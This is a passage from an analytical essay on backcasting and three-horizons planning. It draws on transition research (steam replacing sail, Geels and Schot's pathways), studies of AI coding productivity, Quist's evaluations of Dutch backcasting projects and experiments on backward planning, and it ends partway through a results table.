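AI developers are challengers in some systems and incumbents in others. A company that sells an AI tutor threatens textbook publishers, but it may also be one of the few companies able to train a good enough model. A government rule that makes schools test every AI tutor thoroughly could protect publishers from AI, and also the largest AI developers from smaller ones that can't afford the tests. Similarly, SpaceX is trying to catch up in AI models, but to a start-up that makes coding tools it would look like an incumbent, with more computing power than the start-up could ever buy. Calling a company a challenger or an incumbent therefore means little until a group has named the system it is describing.

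The labels also encourage people to treat capture as a failure, because the method begins with a first horizon that is losing its fit. But a third horizon can be worse than the first. Suppose a start-up builds agents that move money between companies without human approval. A bank buys the start-up, limits the agents to small payments and requires an employee to be able to stop them. All three signs now indicate capture, because the bank owns the innovation, decides how people may use it and earns the revenue, yet the bank's restrictions probably make its customers safer.

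Capture can remove safeguards just as easily. If the start-up had instead built a tool that let customers check their bank's AI independently, the bank could buy it and stop outsiders from using it. Both purchases would show the same signs, although the first makes a dangerous system easier to stop and the second makes one harder to detect. To tell them apart, a group has to ask which of its principles for an acceptable future each purchase helps or harms.

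## What does research on past technological transitions add, and does AI fit it?

Labeling an innovation H2+ or H2− is a guess about what it will do to an established system, and historians can show what some past innovations did. The multi-level perspective explains technological transitions by the interaction of niches (protected spaces for new practices), regimes (established systems of technology and rules) and the landscape (slow outside pressures on both). Geels set out the theory in *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (2001), using the example of British shipping, and the journal version followed in 2002.

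### How steam replaced sail

Steamboats first made money where sailing ships did badly. From 1807 Robert Fulton's *Clermont* carried passengers up the Hudson, a river with poor winds, cheap firewood on its banks and bad roads alongside. In Britain, steam tugs pulled sailing ships in and out of port. Steamers moved onto the oceans mainly because the British government began paying companies in 1838 to carry mail by steam.

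The mail contracts gave shipbuilders time to learn. Early engines needed so much coal that there was little room for cargo, paddle wheels lifted out of the water in rough seas, and heavy boilers bent wooden hulls. During the 1840s, builders worked on screw propellers, iron hulls and more efficient engines largely separately, and they did not combine them until about 1860.

Many things besides the ships held the sailing regime together. Shipbuilders were skilled carpenters without the training or machines to work with iron. Insurers charged high premiums for iron ships, and Lloyd's issued no rules for building them until 1855. Screw propellers shook the stern so badly that cabins had to move to the middle of the ship, which passengers resisted because the stern was the place of honour. Ports were small, dockers unloaded by hand, and steamers on long routes had nowhere to buy coal.

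The regime also had internal problems. A letter between London and America took about two months each way, so a merchant needed at least four months to react to a change in prices. Shipbuilders could not make wooden hulls much longer than 300 feet.

Events outside shipping then gave steamers much larger markets. Famine in Ireland, the revolutions of 1848 and gold in California sent huge numbers of Europeans across the Atlantic. Steamers carried 45 percent of European emigrants in 1863 and 81 percent in 1866. In 1869 the Suez Canal opened a much shorter route to India that had too little wind for sailing ships. Steam's share of British tonnage had risen from 4.7 percent in 1850 to 16.6 percent in 1869. It nearly doubled in the next five years and passed half in 1883.

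Freight switched to steam more slowly than passenger travel, partly because engines needed decades of small improvements. Owners of sailing ships also competed harder. New machinery let them sail with about 30 percent of the former crew, and better charts cut the voyage from England to Australia from 125 days to 92. They moved into cargoes such as wheat and guano, for which a low price mattered more than speed. British ports also had to spend an estimated £159 million on new facilities between 1850 and 1914.

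The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, arrived before the rest of the system it needed. Its designers made it six times larger than other ships so that it could carry enough coal to reach Australia and return. It never made money because there were not enough passengers, cargo or docks for a ship that size. A backcaster who started from the huge steamers of 1900 could have made the same mistake by scheduling the ships before the docks and coaling stations.

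For decades, steam engines mostly supported sailing ships. Steam tugs towed them out to sea against the wind, and the first ocean steamers were sailing ships with an engine added. A three horizons group meeting in 1825 could reasonably have labelled the steam engine H2−, since it made the existing system work better. Geels regards such add-ons and hybrids as a normal phase of a transition. An H2− label on a young technology is therefore weak evidence of its long-term role, and a group should expect to revise it.

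### Four transition pathways

*Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) distinguishes four types of transition, and the replacement of sailing ships is an example of only one. The paper calls these types pathways, meaning general patterns of change rather than the steps of a plan. Which pattern occurs depends on how strong the landscape pressure is, whether an alternative is ready when that pressure arrives, and whether the alternative competes with the regime or fits into it.

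| Transition pathway | Conditions | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moderate pressure, and no alternative is ready | Incumbents change direction and survive | Dutch cities replaced cesspools with sewers after doctors campaigned for hygiene |
| Reconfiguration | Innovations fit into the regime and solve small problems | Incumbents adopt them one by one, until the additions change the basic structure | American factories moved to mass production |
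| Technological substitution | Strong pressure, and a competing alternative is ready | The newcomer replaces the old technology, and often the old firms | Steamships replaced sailing ships |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | Large, sudden pressure on several fronts, and no alternative is ready | Incumbents lose faith, several alternatives compete, and one eventually wins | Americans moved from horses to cars |

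Geels and Schot expect the regime to continue if there is no outside pressure, even if people in niches have developed something better. If pressure builds slowly, a system may go through several pathways in turn. Incumbents first adjust, then adopt new components, and may lose control if neither is enough.

Geels and Schot suggest four signs that an alternative is ready: its developers have settled on a dominant design, powerful backers have joined, its price and performance have improved and people expect them to keep improving, and it has more than 5 percent of the market. Steamships were close to that share when mass emigration began.

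The move from horses to cars shows why it matters whether a replacement is ready. In 1900 Americans bought 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. Five years later they bought 18,699 petrol cars, while sales of the other two had fallen slightly. Electric trams seemed even more secure, since the share of street railways that ran on electricity rose from 16 percent in 1890 to 97 percent in 1902, but passengers began leaving them for cars in the 1920s. A planner who picked the leading technology in 1900 would have been wrong, so it makes sense to support several candidates when a regime breaks up before a replacement is ready.

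According to the chapter on the perspective in Wesche and Hendriks's *Understanding Sustainability Transitions* (2026), researchers increasingly regard substitution as the exception, and changes to whole systems more often follow the reconfiguration pattern. The chapter also reports that the innovations now spreading fastest are mostly ones that leave the existing system in place. Electric cars have spread quickly, while car sharing, which involves giving up car ownership, has remained small.

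### Does a proposed step have a mechanism?

Backcasters can use the multi-level perspective to find questions to ask about each step. Suppose one step is "By 2035, independent auditors check most of the AI systems that banks use."

- **Where can it grow?** A few banks might pay for audits early if the regulator approved their new products faster in return.
- **What holds the present system in place?** Banks have long contracts with AI suppliers, who may not want outsiders examining their systems.
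- **What could open it?** An AI failure that cost a large bank's customers their savings would put pressure on every bank.
- **Would the alternative be ready?** It would need an agreed way of doing audits, enough trained auditors and some paying customers.

If the failure came when only three small audit firms existed, the AI suppliers would probably add their own checks and the banks would keep using those suppliers, which would be transformation. If hundreds of auditors were already working to an accepted standard, the government could make independent audits compulsory within months. Nobody can predict when the failure will come, so planners can't calculate a latest start date from it, but they can say what has to exist beforehand. Steamship builders, for example, had about ten years of subsidised mail before the emigrants came.

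If planners can't answer any of these questions about a step, they have a date for it but no account of how it would happen. Even answering them all doesn't prove that the step will work. In the 1970s, for example, French engineers had a niche for fuel-cell cars but gradually lost their supporters.

Geels and Schot argue that no transition is planned and coordinated from the outset, because different groups only come to agree on a direction along the way. This claim is awkward for backcasting. It disputes an earlier argument by Smith, Stirling and Berkhout that some transitions are deliberate from the start.

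Germany's shift to renewable electricity gives each side some support. A 1990 law required utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90 percent of the retail price. It passed while the government was busy with reunification, and few people expected much from it. In 1994 Angela Merkel, then environment minister, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4 percent of Germany's electricity. By 2022 they supplied 44.6 percent. The government adopted its official transition policy, with targets up to 2050, only after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when the shift was well under way.

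Nobody directed this transition from a plan written in 1990, but supporters of renewables had a law ready when the government's attention was elsewhere, because they had already put several proposals to parliament and lost. Later they organised protests that stopped a cut in the payments. A backcast can help people prepare in this way, even if it can't predict when an opportunity will arise.

### What critics say about the theory

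The diagrams in this research show arrows between levels but no people. Smith and colleagues criticised the theory for leaving too little room for agency and for treating regime change as a single process dominated by rational action. In *The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions* (2011), Geels answered this and six other criticisms. He replied that the processes at every level happen only because people and organisations carry them out, but accepted that the theory needed to say more about power and culture. His reply describes the detailed case studies fairly, but a planner who has only the diagram could still forget to ask who will do the work.

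Others object that the levels have vague boundaries. Replacing coal with gas in power stations changes the regime if the regime is "coal power", but changes only the fuel if the regime is "the electricity system". Geels answers that researchers, like a three horizons group, should first decide which system they are studying and then apply the levels to it. Sorrell (2017), in *Explaining Sociotechnical Transitions*, still found the line between systems and regimes ambiguous.

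The most serious objection for planners is that the research relies on hindsight. Sorrell points out that most of the evidence comes from single historical cases and secondary sources. A historian who knows that steam prevailed can pick out the events that led to that outcome and call them niches and pressures. Geels and Schot acknowledge that their examples are all successful transitions and that some mix two pathways. In 2011 Geels defended the case studies, arguing that research on something this complex always requires interpretation and cannot follow a fixed procedure.

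That defends the histories as accounts of the past, but doesn't show that the theory can predict anything. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research across several disciplines, notes that the theory relies mostly on metaphor and qualitative cases, not formal models that could anticipate when a new regime will overtake an old one. Researchers have applied it to hundreds of cases, but to test it properly they would have to name a transition's pathway in advance and then wait to see whether the transition follows it. Until they do, planners can use the theory as a source of questions but shouldn't take probabilities or dates from it.

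### Where AI fits badly

In most of the historical cases, outsiders with little money developed the new technology, whereas some of the world's richest companies are developing AI. This difference does not rule out a fit, because Geels defines a niche by how people use a technology, not by the size of the company that makes it. A large developer can be a newcomer to teaching or law. Investors' money can also protect a new product from the market, much as mail contracts protected steamships.

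However, money makes the signs of readiness harder to interpret. Steam took decades to attract powerful backers, so their arrival suggested the technology was ready. A new AI product from a large company has such a backer from its first day. Its design may also keep changing after millions of people have started using it. In only a few years, programmers have gone from tools that complete a line of code to agents that work alone. A company that reorganises its work around one kind of tool may have to do it again for the next.

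AI also enters many regimes at once. Geels anticipated something like this when he distinguished a transition in one area of life from the spread of a technology through the whole economy. Electricity changed the economy through a series of separate transitions in trams, lighting, factory power and industrial heating. A backcaster can likewise treat AI in schools, hospitals and software as separate transitions, each with its own regulators, habits and equipment.

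The comparison with electricity has limits. A tram, a lamp and a factory motor were different products, and a fault in one did not affect the others. But a school, a hospital and a software company may all use the same AI model, so one decision by its developer can affect all three on the same day. Separate backcasts for each could miss this shared dependence.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) takes the opposite approach and treats AI itself as one very large regime, with its own infrastructure and governance. This helps with questions about who controls chips and data centres. It is less useful to a head teacher, whose problems come mostly from exams, timetables and parents. A planning group may need both kinds of analysis, and should check whether its plan for schools assumes something about AI suppliers that the wider analysis contradicts.

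The landscape is the hardest part of the theory to apply to AI. Geels and Schot define it as the context that people in niches and regimes cannot influence in the short run. The Irish famine, for example, was a landscape event that shipowners did not cause. Steamships did eventually change the landscape, since cheap transport brought American grain to Europe and contributed to a farming crisis, but this took decades. AI companies may change employment, electricity demand and politics while their products are still new, and those changes can then put pressure on the regimes the companies want to enter.

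Whether AI belongs to the landscape also depends on whose position is being considered. For a school, AI is an outside pressure because teachers can't stop pupils from having access to it at home, whereas the company that makes it can change it at short notice. Anyone who describes AI as a pressure that society must adapt to is therefore taking the school's position, and may overlook the people who could change the technology.

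The pathways can still help the school plan. If homework essays lose their value before anyone has developed a good replacement, the likely pattern is de-alignment, with teachers trying oral exams, supervised writing and AI tutors at the same time. The school would be better off testing several of these on a small scale while most parents and universities still trust the old system.

### What software work shows about the slow parts

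Software is a good test because AI has spread quickly there and researchers can measure several stages of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

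The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the 180 percent increase in coding activity came with 50 percent more projects and only 30 percent more releases to users. IT Brew reports that agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests (proposed changes for colleagues to check) by 65 percent, and releases by 20 percent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, meaning human steps that limit the whole chain. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. A higher elasticity means that one can more easily replace the other, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

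A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. Let C be the coding that AI speeds up and H the human work that remains, such as deciding what to build and checking it. Set both to 1 at the start and give them equal weight:

Output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3.

| Coding (C) | Human steps (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
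| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.80 |

The equal weights are an assumption made for illustration, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Once coding has risen by 180 percent, even unlimited further coding adds almost nothing to output. Getting 50 percent more out of the human steps brings the total increase in output to 80 percent. Someone planning for more useful software should therefore spend most of their effort on the slow human steps.

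Companies can change those steps, though. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12 percent when they started using the tools, and doubled only after roughly nine months. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days. The additional pull requests were also larger, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces.

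Reviewers could not keep up, and the company moved much of the checking from people to automated tools. This looks like reconfiguration, because using AI to speed up one task overloaded the next, and the company then changed that task too. American factories went through something similar with electricity. Owners first put an electric motor between the old steam engine and the shaft that drove every machine. They could rearrange the factory only after each machine had its own motor. Ford began experimenting with the assembly line in 1913, more than twenty years after some industries began running machine tools with motors.

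Neither software study was a randomised experiment. Developers at the company chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and He and colleagues say they cannot determine the exact size of the effect. The 30 percent figure may also reflect an early stage of a longer change, and newer tools may take over more of the human steps. Releases are an imperfect measure because one can contain many more improvements than another.

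Some slow-changing parts of the regime are outside the companies. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. People have limited time to use apps, and faster programming doesn't give them more. These figures would miss programs that people write just for themselves, which may be where AI helps most. If the goal of a backcast is to give non-programmers software that suits them, planners should therefore count the people whose problem has been solved rather than lines of code or new apps.

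The slow steps also differ in purpose. Unloading ships by hand did not protect the cargo, so ports lost little by bringing in cranes. Code review is slow partly because a second person has to understand the change. At the company that automated it, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That is reassuring, but people reverse only the mistakes they notice. A plan to speed up review should also specify who will still understand the software well enough to repair it when the automated checks miss something.

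## Have backcasting and three horizons studies changed decisions?

The most detailed evidence comes from Quist, who traced what became of three Dutch backcasting projects five to ten years after they finished. He read the project files, interviewed participants, and looked in research, business, government and public interest groups for activities that continued a project's agenda or owed much to it. Two projects had considerable follow-up, and the third had almost none. Even the two successful projects got no further than niches (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011, *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting: From vision to niche*).

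| | Protein foods | Land use | Household nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1993–1996 | 1993–1997 | 1998–2000 |
| Aim | New foods replace 40 percent of Dutch meat | Farmland also serves nature, recreation, water and energy | Households eat with a twentieth of the environmental impact |
| People involved | 100–150 | 100–150 | 40–50 |
| Who paid | Ministries and three companies | Ministries and regional organisations | The European Union |
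| Visions | One | One | Three |
| Main follow-up | A research programme and some product development | Eight projects and a change in local planning rules | Three proposals that nobody funded |

### The protein project

The protein project grew out of a 1992 proposal for a meat-like product that would do far less environmental damage than meat. Some members of the National Council for Agricultural Research opposed it and wanted to concentrate on making livestock farming more profitable. The council accepted the subject only after long discussions and a change of name from "alternative protein sources" to the more neutral "Novel Protein Foods".

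The project team expected the new foods to replace 5 percent of Dutch meat by 2005 and 40 percent by 2035. Participants strongly agreed that 5 percent would be easy, but many did not share the 40 percent goal. The 2035 date comes from the thesis, while lecture slides from TU Delft (2007) have 2040.

The largest follow-up was Profetas, a research programme on plant protein that ran from 1999 to 2004 and involved about 50 people. In 1995 the Dutch research council NWO wanted to fund interdisciplinary work on an environmental problem. A small group of scientists discussed possible topics and suggested building on the results of Sustainable Technology Development, the government programme behind the protein project. The programme's chair was a member of that group. NWO would probably have funded work on some environmental subject anyway, so the backcasting project mainly influenced which subject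 it chose.

Profetas cost about 2.9 million guilders, or €1.3 million. Academic funders supplied 2.2 million guilders and the Ministry of Agriculture 0.4 million. Five companies and a food research institute paid the remaining 0.3 million, so companies contributed at most a tenth. Three of the five companies then left. One was Boekos, the main Dutch producer of meat alternatives, which had joined several of the follow-up activities. Another food group bought Boekos in 2001 and ended all its non-meat work. The purchase amounted to capture, although Boekos had always earned most of its money from meat.

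Other companies made some progress. DSM spent years developing an ingredient from mould, then postponed its launch at the end of 2004 because a supermarket price war had made meat too cheap to compete with. In 2005 the dairy company Campina launched Valess, a meat substitute made from milk, with a €3 million marketing campaign. Campina had taken part in one of the protein project's early discussion meetings, but Quist could not confirm a connection. An independent Dutch cook had invented the product and sold Campina the patent. Quist still listed Valess among the project's follow-ups and spin-offs, so his list probably overstates the project's influence.

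Because it was hard to get consumers to accept meat alternatives, a group at Wageningen University also switched its research to using plant proteins as feed for farmed fish and veal calves. This could still reduce environmental damage, but it would help livestock farmers stay in business, which makes it H2− for anyone whose third horizon is a diet with much less meat.

The government gradually withdrew its support for vegetarian foods. The Ministry of the Environment had backed them, but in 2001 responsibility for food passed to the Ministry of Agriculture, where officials worried about competition with meat. By 2004 they thought the government had supported the new foods enough and should leave the rest to the market. In 2006 the minister told parliament that the government could not dictate a change in the proteins people eat.

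### What became of the 40 percent target?

When Quist did his interviews, consumption of meat alternatives was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year but still made up less than 5 percent of the market. The country had therefore missed the target that participants considered easy. The growth rate looked promising, though, because a product with 4 percent of a stable market would reach 40 percent in 17 to 24 years at that rate, in this case between 2022 and 2029.

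Despite that growth, Dutch meat consumption fell only slightly, from roughly 78 kilograms per person in 2005 to roughly 75 kilograms in the early 2020s, measured by carcass weight. If new foods had replaced 40 percent of the 2005 amount, consumption would have fallen to about 47 kilograms. With nine years left before 2035, it is still far above that level.

Meat alternatives did become ordinary supermarket products, and large companies bought some of the brands. Planet Green, a small Dutch brand founded in 1997, could not survive the price war alone and became part of another brand, Vivera, which JBS, the world's largest meat company, bought in 2021. Unilever, one of the protein project's original funders, bought a different Dutch brand, The Vegetarian Butcher, in 2018 and agreed in 2025 to sell it to Vivera. A meat company can get these products into far more shops than a small producer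 could, but its main business is still meat.

Dutch policy has changed more than Dutch diets. In the early 2020s the government set a goal that half of the protein people eat should come from plants by 2030, compared with about 43 percent in a national survey from 2019 to 2021. This goes well beyond the minister's position in 2006, but it differs from the project's goal because it counts protein from foods like bread and beans as well as from meat alternatives. It is also hard to credit the backcast with the change, because by then climate targets and a bitter dispute over nitrogen pollution from livestock had given ministers other strong reasons to want people to eat less meat.

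### The land-use project

Researchers on the land-use project wanted to show that the same land could serve several purposes, and tested the idea in Winterswijk, a farming region in the eastern Netherlands. They asked regional organisations about their long-term goals and combined the answers into maps. Much of the area was physically suitable for between five and ten uses at once, such as pasture, forest, recreation and water storage. The researchers estimated that the region could cut its environmental burden by up to a factor of 10, half the programme's target.

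The project manager, Oskar de Kuijer, persuaded regional organisations to contribute money and set up a steering group of twenty members. In 1997 the province of Gelderland agreed to coordinate the next stage, and it eventually provided about €5 million in money and staff time. The eight follow-up projects still could not start until late 1999. The minister of agriculture had praised the plan at its launch, but the ministry gave it no separate budget, so each project had to apply to existing funds.

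The results were mixed. Fourteen farmers returned to older methods on some of their fields so that more kinds of plants could grow there, and eight farmers and landowners combined fruit, nuts and mushrooms with timber and grazing. Two other land projects never got beyond planning. Engineers designed a pig stable that would cut emissions by 90 percent and reuse the animals' heat. But it would have added €3 to €4 to the cost of each pig, and an outbreak of swine fever left farmers short of money. The company Nutreco built a cheaper, less ambitious version elsewhere.

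The clearest effect on a public decision was in local planning. The municipality of Winterswijk and regional authorities repeated the backcasting procedure when they drew up a plan for the municipality's eastern part. The resulting rules encouraged several uses of the same land, whereas plans of this kind usually made farming less intensive but kept each area for a single purpose.

De Kuijer's consultancy later used the procedure in other regions, including the Noordwaard, a river area with a budget of about €300 million. The government was spending that money because it needed land that rivers could flood safely, so the sum shouldn't be counted as a result of backcasting. The planners used ideas from Winterswijk to work out how farming, nature and flooding could share the area, but they would have had to do something with the land anyway.

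### The household project

Quist himself ran the household project, which was the Dutch part of SusHouse. Participants developed three visions for 2050. In one, intelligent kitchens order food and manage the cooking. In another, neighbours eat at a local food centre or collect meals from it. In the third, households grow much of their own food and buy most of the rest nearby.

Analysts who assessed the visions found that the food centre could increase energy use, because existing restaurants use more energy than people cooking at home. Many environmentalists had assumed that replacing products with shared services would reduce environmental damage. The project did reveal a conflict that its participants might otherwise have missed.

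The study had very little effect on what anybody did afterwards. Participants prepared three proposals, on kitchen equipment for the new protein foods, on cooperation between food and kitchen companies, and on sustainable catering. They requested €450,000 for each of two proposals. Funding bodies turned all three down, and none of the participating organisations was willing or able to pay for the work. The two companies that had shown most interest, Boekos and the kitchen manufacturer Atag, dropped the subject after takeovers.

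The British and Hungarian parts of the study had a similar outcome. There was some follow-up, but the researchers who had organised the workshops did most of it. In Britain, they tried and failed to interest participating companies in a shorter version of the exercise.

### Why did two projects get further?

Quist concludes that participatory backcasting can lead to substantial follow-up but does not do so automatically. Follow-up usually began when someone who had taken part in the project, or heard about it, saw an opportunity for their own organisation. They then had to win support from their superiors, find partners and raise money. Several features of the two successful projects made this easier.

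Each successful project had a vision champion, a respected person who promoted the vision through their own contacts. In the protein project, this was the project manager, Hans Linsen, a former director of Unilever Research in the Netherlands who later chaired the Profetas programme committee. De Kuijer championed the land-use vision until a member of the provincial government took over. In the household project, Quist had to stay neutral between the three visions, and no participant championed any of them.

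Senior officials at five ministries backed Sustainable Technology Development, which had its own office outside the government. The land-use proposal went ahead even though people at the Ministry of Agriculture resisted it. The household project belonged to a university department and had no such protection.

Companies and regional bodies co-funded the successful projects. An organisation that has spent its own money has a reason to use the results, and its managers have already had to defend the project internally. In the household project, most participants gave only a day or two of their time.

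The protein and land-use teams each developed a single vision in increasing detail. Participants in the household study learned from comparing three visions, but each vision had different supporters and none attracted enough. Quist and his colleagues later proposed adding separate meetings for the people most interested in each vision. This might preserve some of the benefit of offering several futures, which matters when participants disagree about what they want.

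The organisers of the household project mainly aimed to develop and test a method. The European Union did not accept follow-up as a core objective of a research project and would not pay for it. By contrast, the protein team spent much of its final year meeting companies and preparing proposals.

Quist's research suggests that participation alone does not produce commitment. Household participants had the most influence over the content, since the visions and proposals came directly from their workshops. In the two successful projects, most participants had little or moderate influence, and small, carefully chosen groups made the important choices at a few key moments. Influence over a plan did not give participants the money or authority to carry it out.

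The people who continued the work also changed the visions to suit themselves. The Profetas researchers dropped the 40 percent target, concentrated on peas and added the goal of feeding a growing world population. The Ministry of the Environment turned a vision for 2035 into support for vegetarian products already on sale. Most of the later protein activities fitted the project team's published seven-part agenda, even though nobody coordinated them. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the agenda covered education, consumer research, basic science, product development, crop growing and regulation, so almost any work on meat alternatives would have fitted it.

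### Would it have happened anyway?

Quist's three cases cannot show which of these features mattered, because the two successful projects had nearly all of them and the household project had nearly none. The successful projects also came from the same national programme, had more than twice as many participants, lasted longer and had about three more years in which follow-up could appear. Any of these differences might explain the result. Co-funding may also have been a sign of later success rather than a cause of it, since companies tend to put money into ideas they already find promising.

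All three projects dealt with food or farming in one small, wealthy country whose government paid for much of the research. It is hard to know whether a champion and some co-funding would achieve as much where public money is scarce, or in an industry dominated by a few foreign companies.

Quist was also close to the work he evaluated. He had run the household project and been a junior member of the protein team. Vergragt, one of his supervisors, had co-written the proposal for Sustainable Technology Development, and Robinson, who gave backcasting its name, sat on the committee that examined the thesis. Quist's *Research Profile* lists the evaluation of such projects alongside new backcasting studies. These connections gave him access to people and documents that an outsider might not have found, and he was frank about the failure of his own project. But many of his interviewees had also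 worked on the projects, and people tend to remember their own work as influential.

The largest gap is the lack of any comparison with what would have happened without the projects. A researcher who starts from a project and looks for later activities that stem from it will tend to find some. Quist tried to correct for this by listing outside influences, and several of them were strong. Animal diseases and worries about animal welfare were already increasing demand for meat alternatives, and most small producers carried on with their own plans. Siemens brought one element of the intelligent kitchen to market, a front door that accepts food deliveries when nobody is home, without any apparent help from the household project.

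A better comparison might have been possible for Sustainable Technology Development, which ran fifteen backcasting projects and whose founders had considered more topics than they pursued. An evaluator could have checked whether the rejected topics attracted less research money and led to fewer products over the next ten years than the chosen ones. The founders presumably chose the topics they thought most promising, so the two groups would have differed anyway, but the comparison would have given some idea of how much happens without a backcast.

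Even if the projects did cause their follow-up, the backward reasoning may have contributed little. The protein team did most of its backcasting late in the project, and Quist found it hard to tell afterwards which parts of the plan came from looking backward and which from ordinary forward planning. A well-funded project with a respected manager and an ambitious goal might have achieved as much without reasoning backward. To isolate the effect of planning backward, researchers would have to give similar people the same problem and vary only the direction in which they plan.

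### Later evaluations

Pesch and Quist (2010), in *Sustainable innovation backcasting and participatory decision making*, called the evidence on follow-up promising but noted that nobody had tested whether backcasting corrects the way elections, lobbying and markets favour short-term and narrow interests, as its supporters hope. They also identified a dilemma in choosing participants. A project needs people with enough influence to change an institution, but those people usually depend most on the institution as it is. In the protein project, for example, the Ministry of Agriculture could do a great deal for meat alternatives but also regarded the meat industry as economically important.

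*Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning using 10 cases* (van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues, 2023) compares projects in Africa, Europe and North America that used backcasting or similar methods to plan for climate change. Its framework covers the resources and setting each project started with, its process and methods, its results, and its impact. Separating results from impact is sensible, since the household project produced three well-developed visions but had almost no impact.

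Van der Voorn and colleagues recommend better modelling and more participation by marginal groups. They also want planners to look for robust elements (measures that make sense in several futures) and to prepare for switching between pathways or combining them. Finally, they recommend helping people use the results in practice and in decisions, which suggests that this was still a weakness more than fifteen years after Quist's thesis. The comparison extends the evidence well beyond Dutch food and farming. But all ten projects used backcasting or something like it, so they are more useful for improving the method than for testing whether it helps planners.

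Local Agenda 21, a worldwide effort to involve communities in sustainability planning after the 1992 Rio summit, is a related warning. Its local processes were not necessarily backcasts, though many included a vision of the future. Quist, Wittmayer and colleagues, in *Combining backcasting and transition management in the community arena*, report that these processes involved citizens to an unprecedented degree but did not get beyond flagship projects. One explanation is that participants had no formal decision-making power. Another is that organisers sought quick agreement and avoided subjects that might cause disagreement. A group can produce an attractive vision this way, but the disagreements return when someone has to pay for it or give something up.

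### The evidence for three horizons

The evidence that the three horizons method changes decisions is even weaker. The 2016 paper by Sharpe and colleagues draws on roughly 180 uses of the method but was expressly not a test of it. Those uses are good evidence that organisations find the method worth trying. They don't show how often anyone acted differently afterwards, because facilitators are more likely to hear from satisfied clients and to remember the sessions that went well.

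The paper's examples also do not show that decisions changed. Scotland was already introducing its new curriculum, so the workshop was not the reason for the change, though it may have improved how the education authority carried it out. The better understanding among members of the rural commission is worthwhile in itself, but finding out whether it affected rural policy would require comparing the commission's recommendations with what its members wanted at the start and checking which recommendations governments adopted.

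Facilitators could collect much better evidence at little cost. Before a session, each organisation could write down what it planned to do over the next two years and how much it had budgeted. A researcher who had not run the session could contact every organisation, including those that had lost interest, after one year and again after five. The session could not have prompted any action that an organisation had already budgeted for. For new actions, the researcher could ask who had proposed them, when, and what else had changed in the meantime. Asking the same questions of similar organisations that had held an ordinary strategy meeting instead would also help.

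## Does working backward reveal steps and conflicts that working forward misses?

Quist could not tell which parts of the Dutch protein plan came from working backward. Psychologists have avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to plan forward or backward. Most of their experiments involve exams, essays and job interviews, so they are better evidence about an individual's plans for the next two weeks than about national planning over a decade.

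### Does it help to treat the future as the past?

Backcasters often ask people to imagine that the end state has already arrived and to explain how it happened. In 1973 the psychologist Janet Bavelas asked one group to write the itinerary of a professor who *will take* a six-week trip to Europe, and another group to write one for a professor who *took* the trip. According to Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, people who wrote about the past trip produced more detailed and more sensible itineraries.

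But a past trip is also one that definitely happened. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington separated time from certainty. They asked people to explain events set in the past or the future, and presented the outcome as either certain or only possible. Whether the event was past or future made little difference. When the outcome was presented as certain, people wrote longer explanations and gave more reasons that referred to particular incidents. For example, they might explain a failed party by writing that the host fell ill that afternoon, rather than that parties are often dull.

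If treating success as certain produces the detail in a plan, forward planners can get that detail too. A group could assume that it succeeds by 2036 and ask what steps it took, starting with the first.

SmartCompany describes this "prospective hindsight" as the basis of the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the reasons. Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised it, wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Managers often repeat this figure, but Mitchell and colleagues compared the kinds of explanation people gave and did not test whether they were correct.

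Rollier and Turner's own experiment is closer to real planning. They gave 64 professional planners two simulated business tasks, one with a scenario set in the future and one with a scenario written as if it had already happened. The planners wrote more planning statements for the scenario written in the past, and raters scored those plans higher overall. Ünlü (2024), in *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, summarises their 1994 published version less favourably, saying that the planners produced more ideas but not necessarily better ones.

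Rollier and Turner also describe a 1984 field study by Boland, who gave a film library's managers accounting reports dated several years in the future. The managers pretended the figures were real and explained what they had done to produce them. One manager found that he disliked the result of an activity he had previously wanted to fund. Backcasters hope to expose this kind of conflict, although the example is one man's account of one exercise.

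Treating a future as certain can also make it seem more likely than the evidence warrants. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, describes people's inability to recapture the uncertainty they felt before an event. Explaining an invented event can have a similar effect. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked people to explain an event in a patient's later life, such as running for office. Afterward, people thought the event was more likely, even when they knew that nobody had any evidence for it. A group that spends a day explaining how its vision came true may likewise become more confident in the vision without any new reason to be.

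### Backward plans and deadlines

Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, tested whether planning backward corrects people's tendency to expect to finish sooner than they do. In four experiments, they told participants to plan backward, plan forward, or simply plan, then asked how long before the deadline participants expected to finish.

| Task | People | Backward | Forward | No set direction |
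|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get ready for an imagined date | 232 | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
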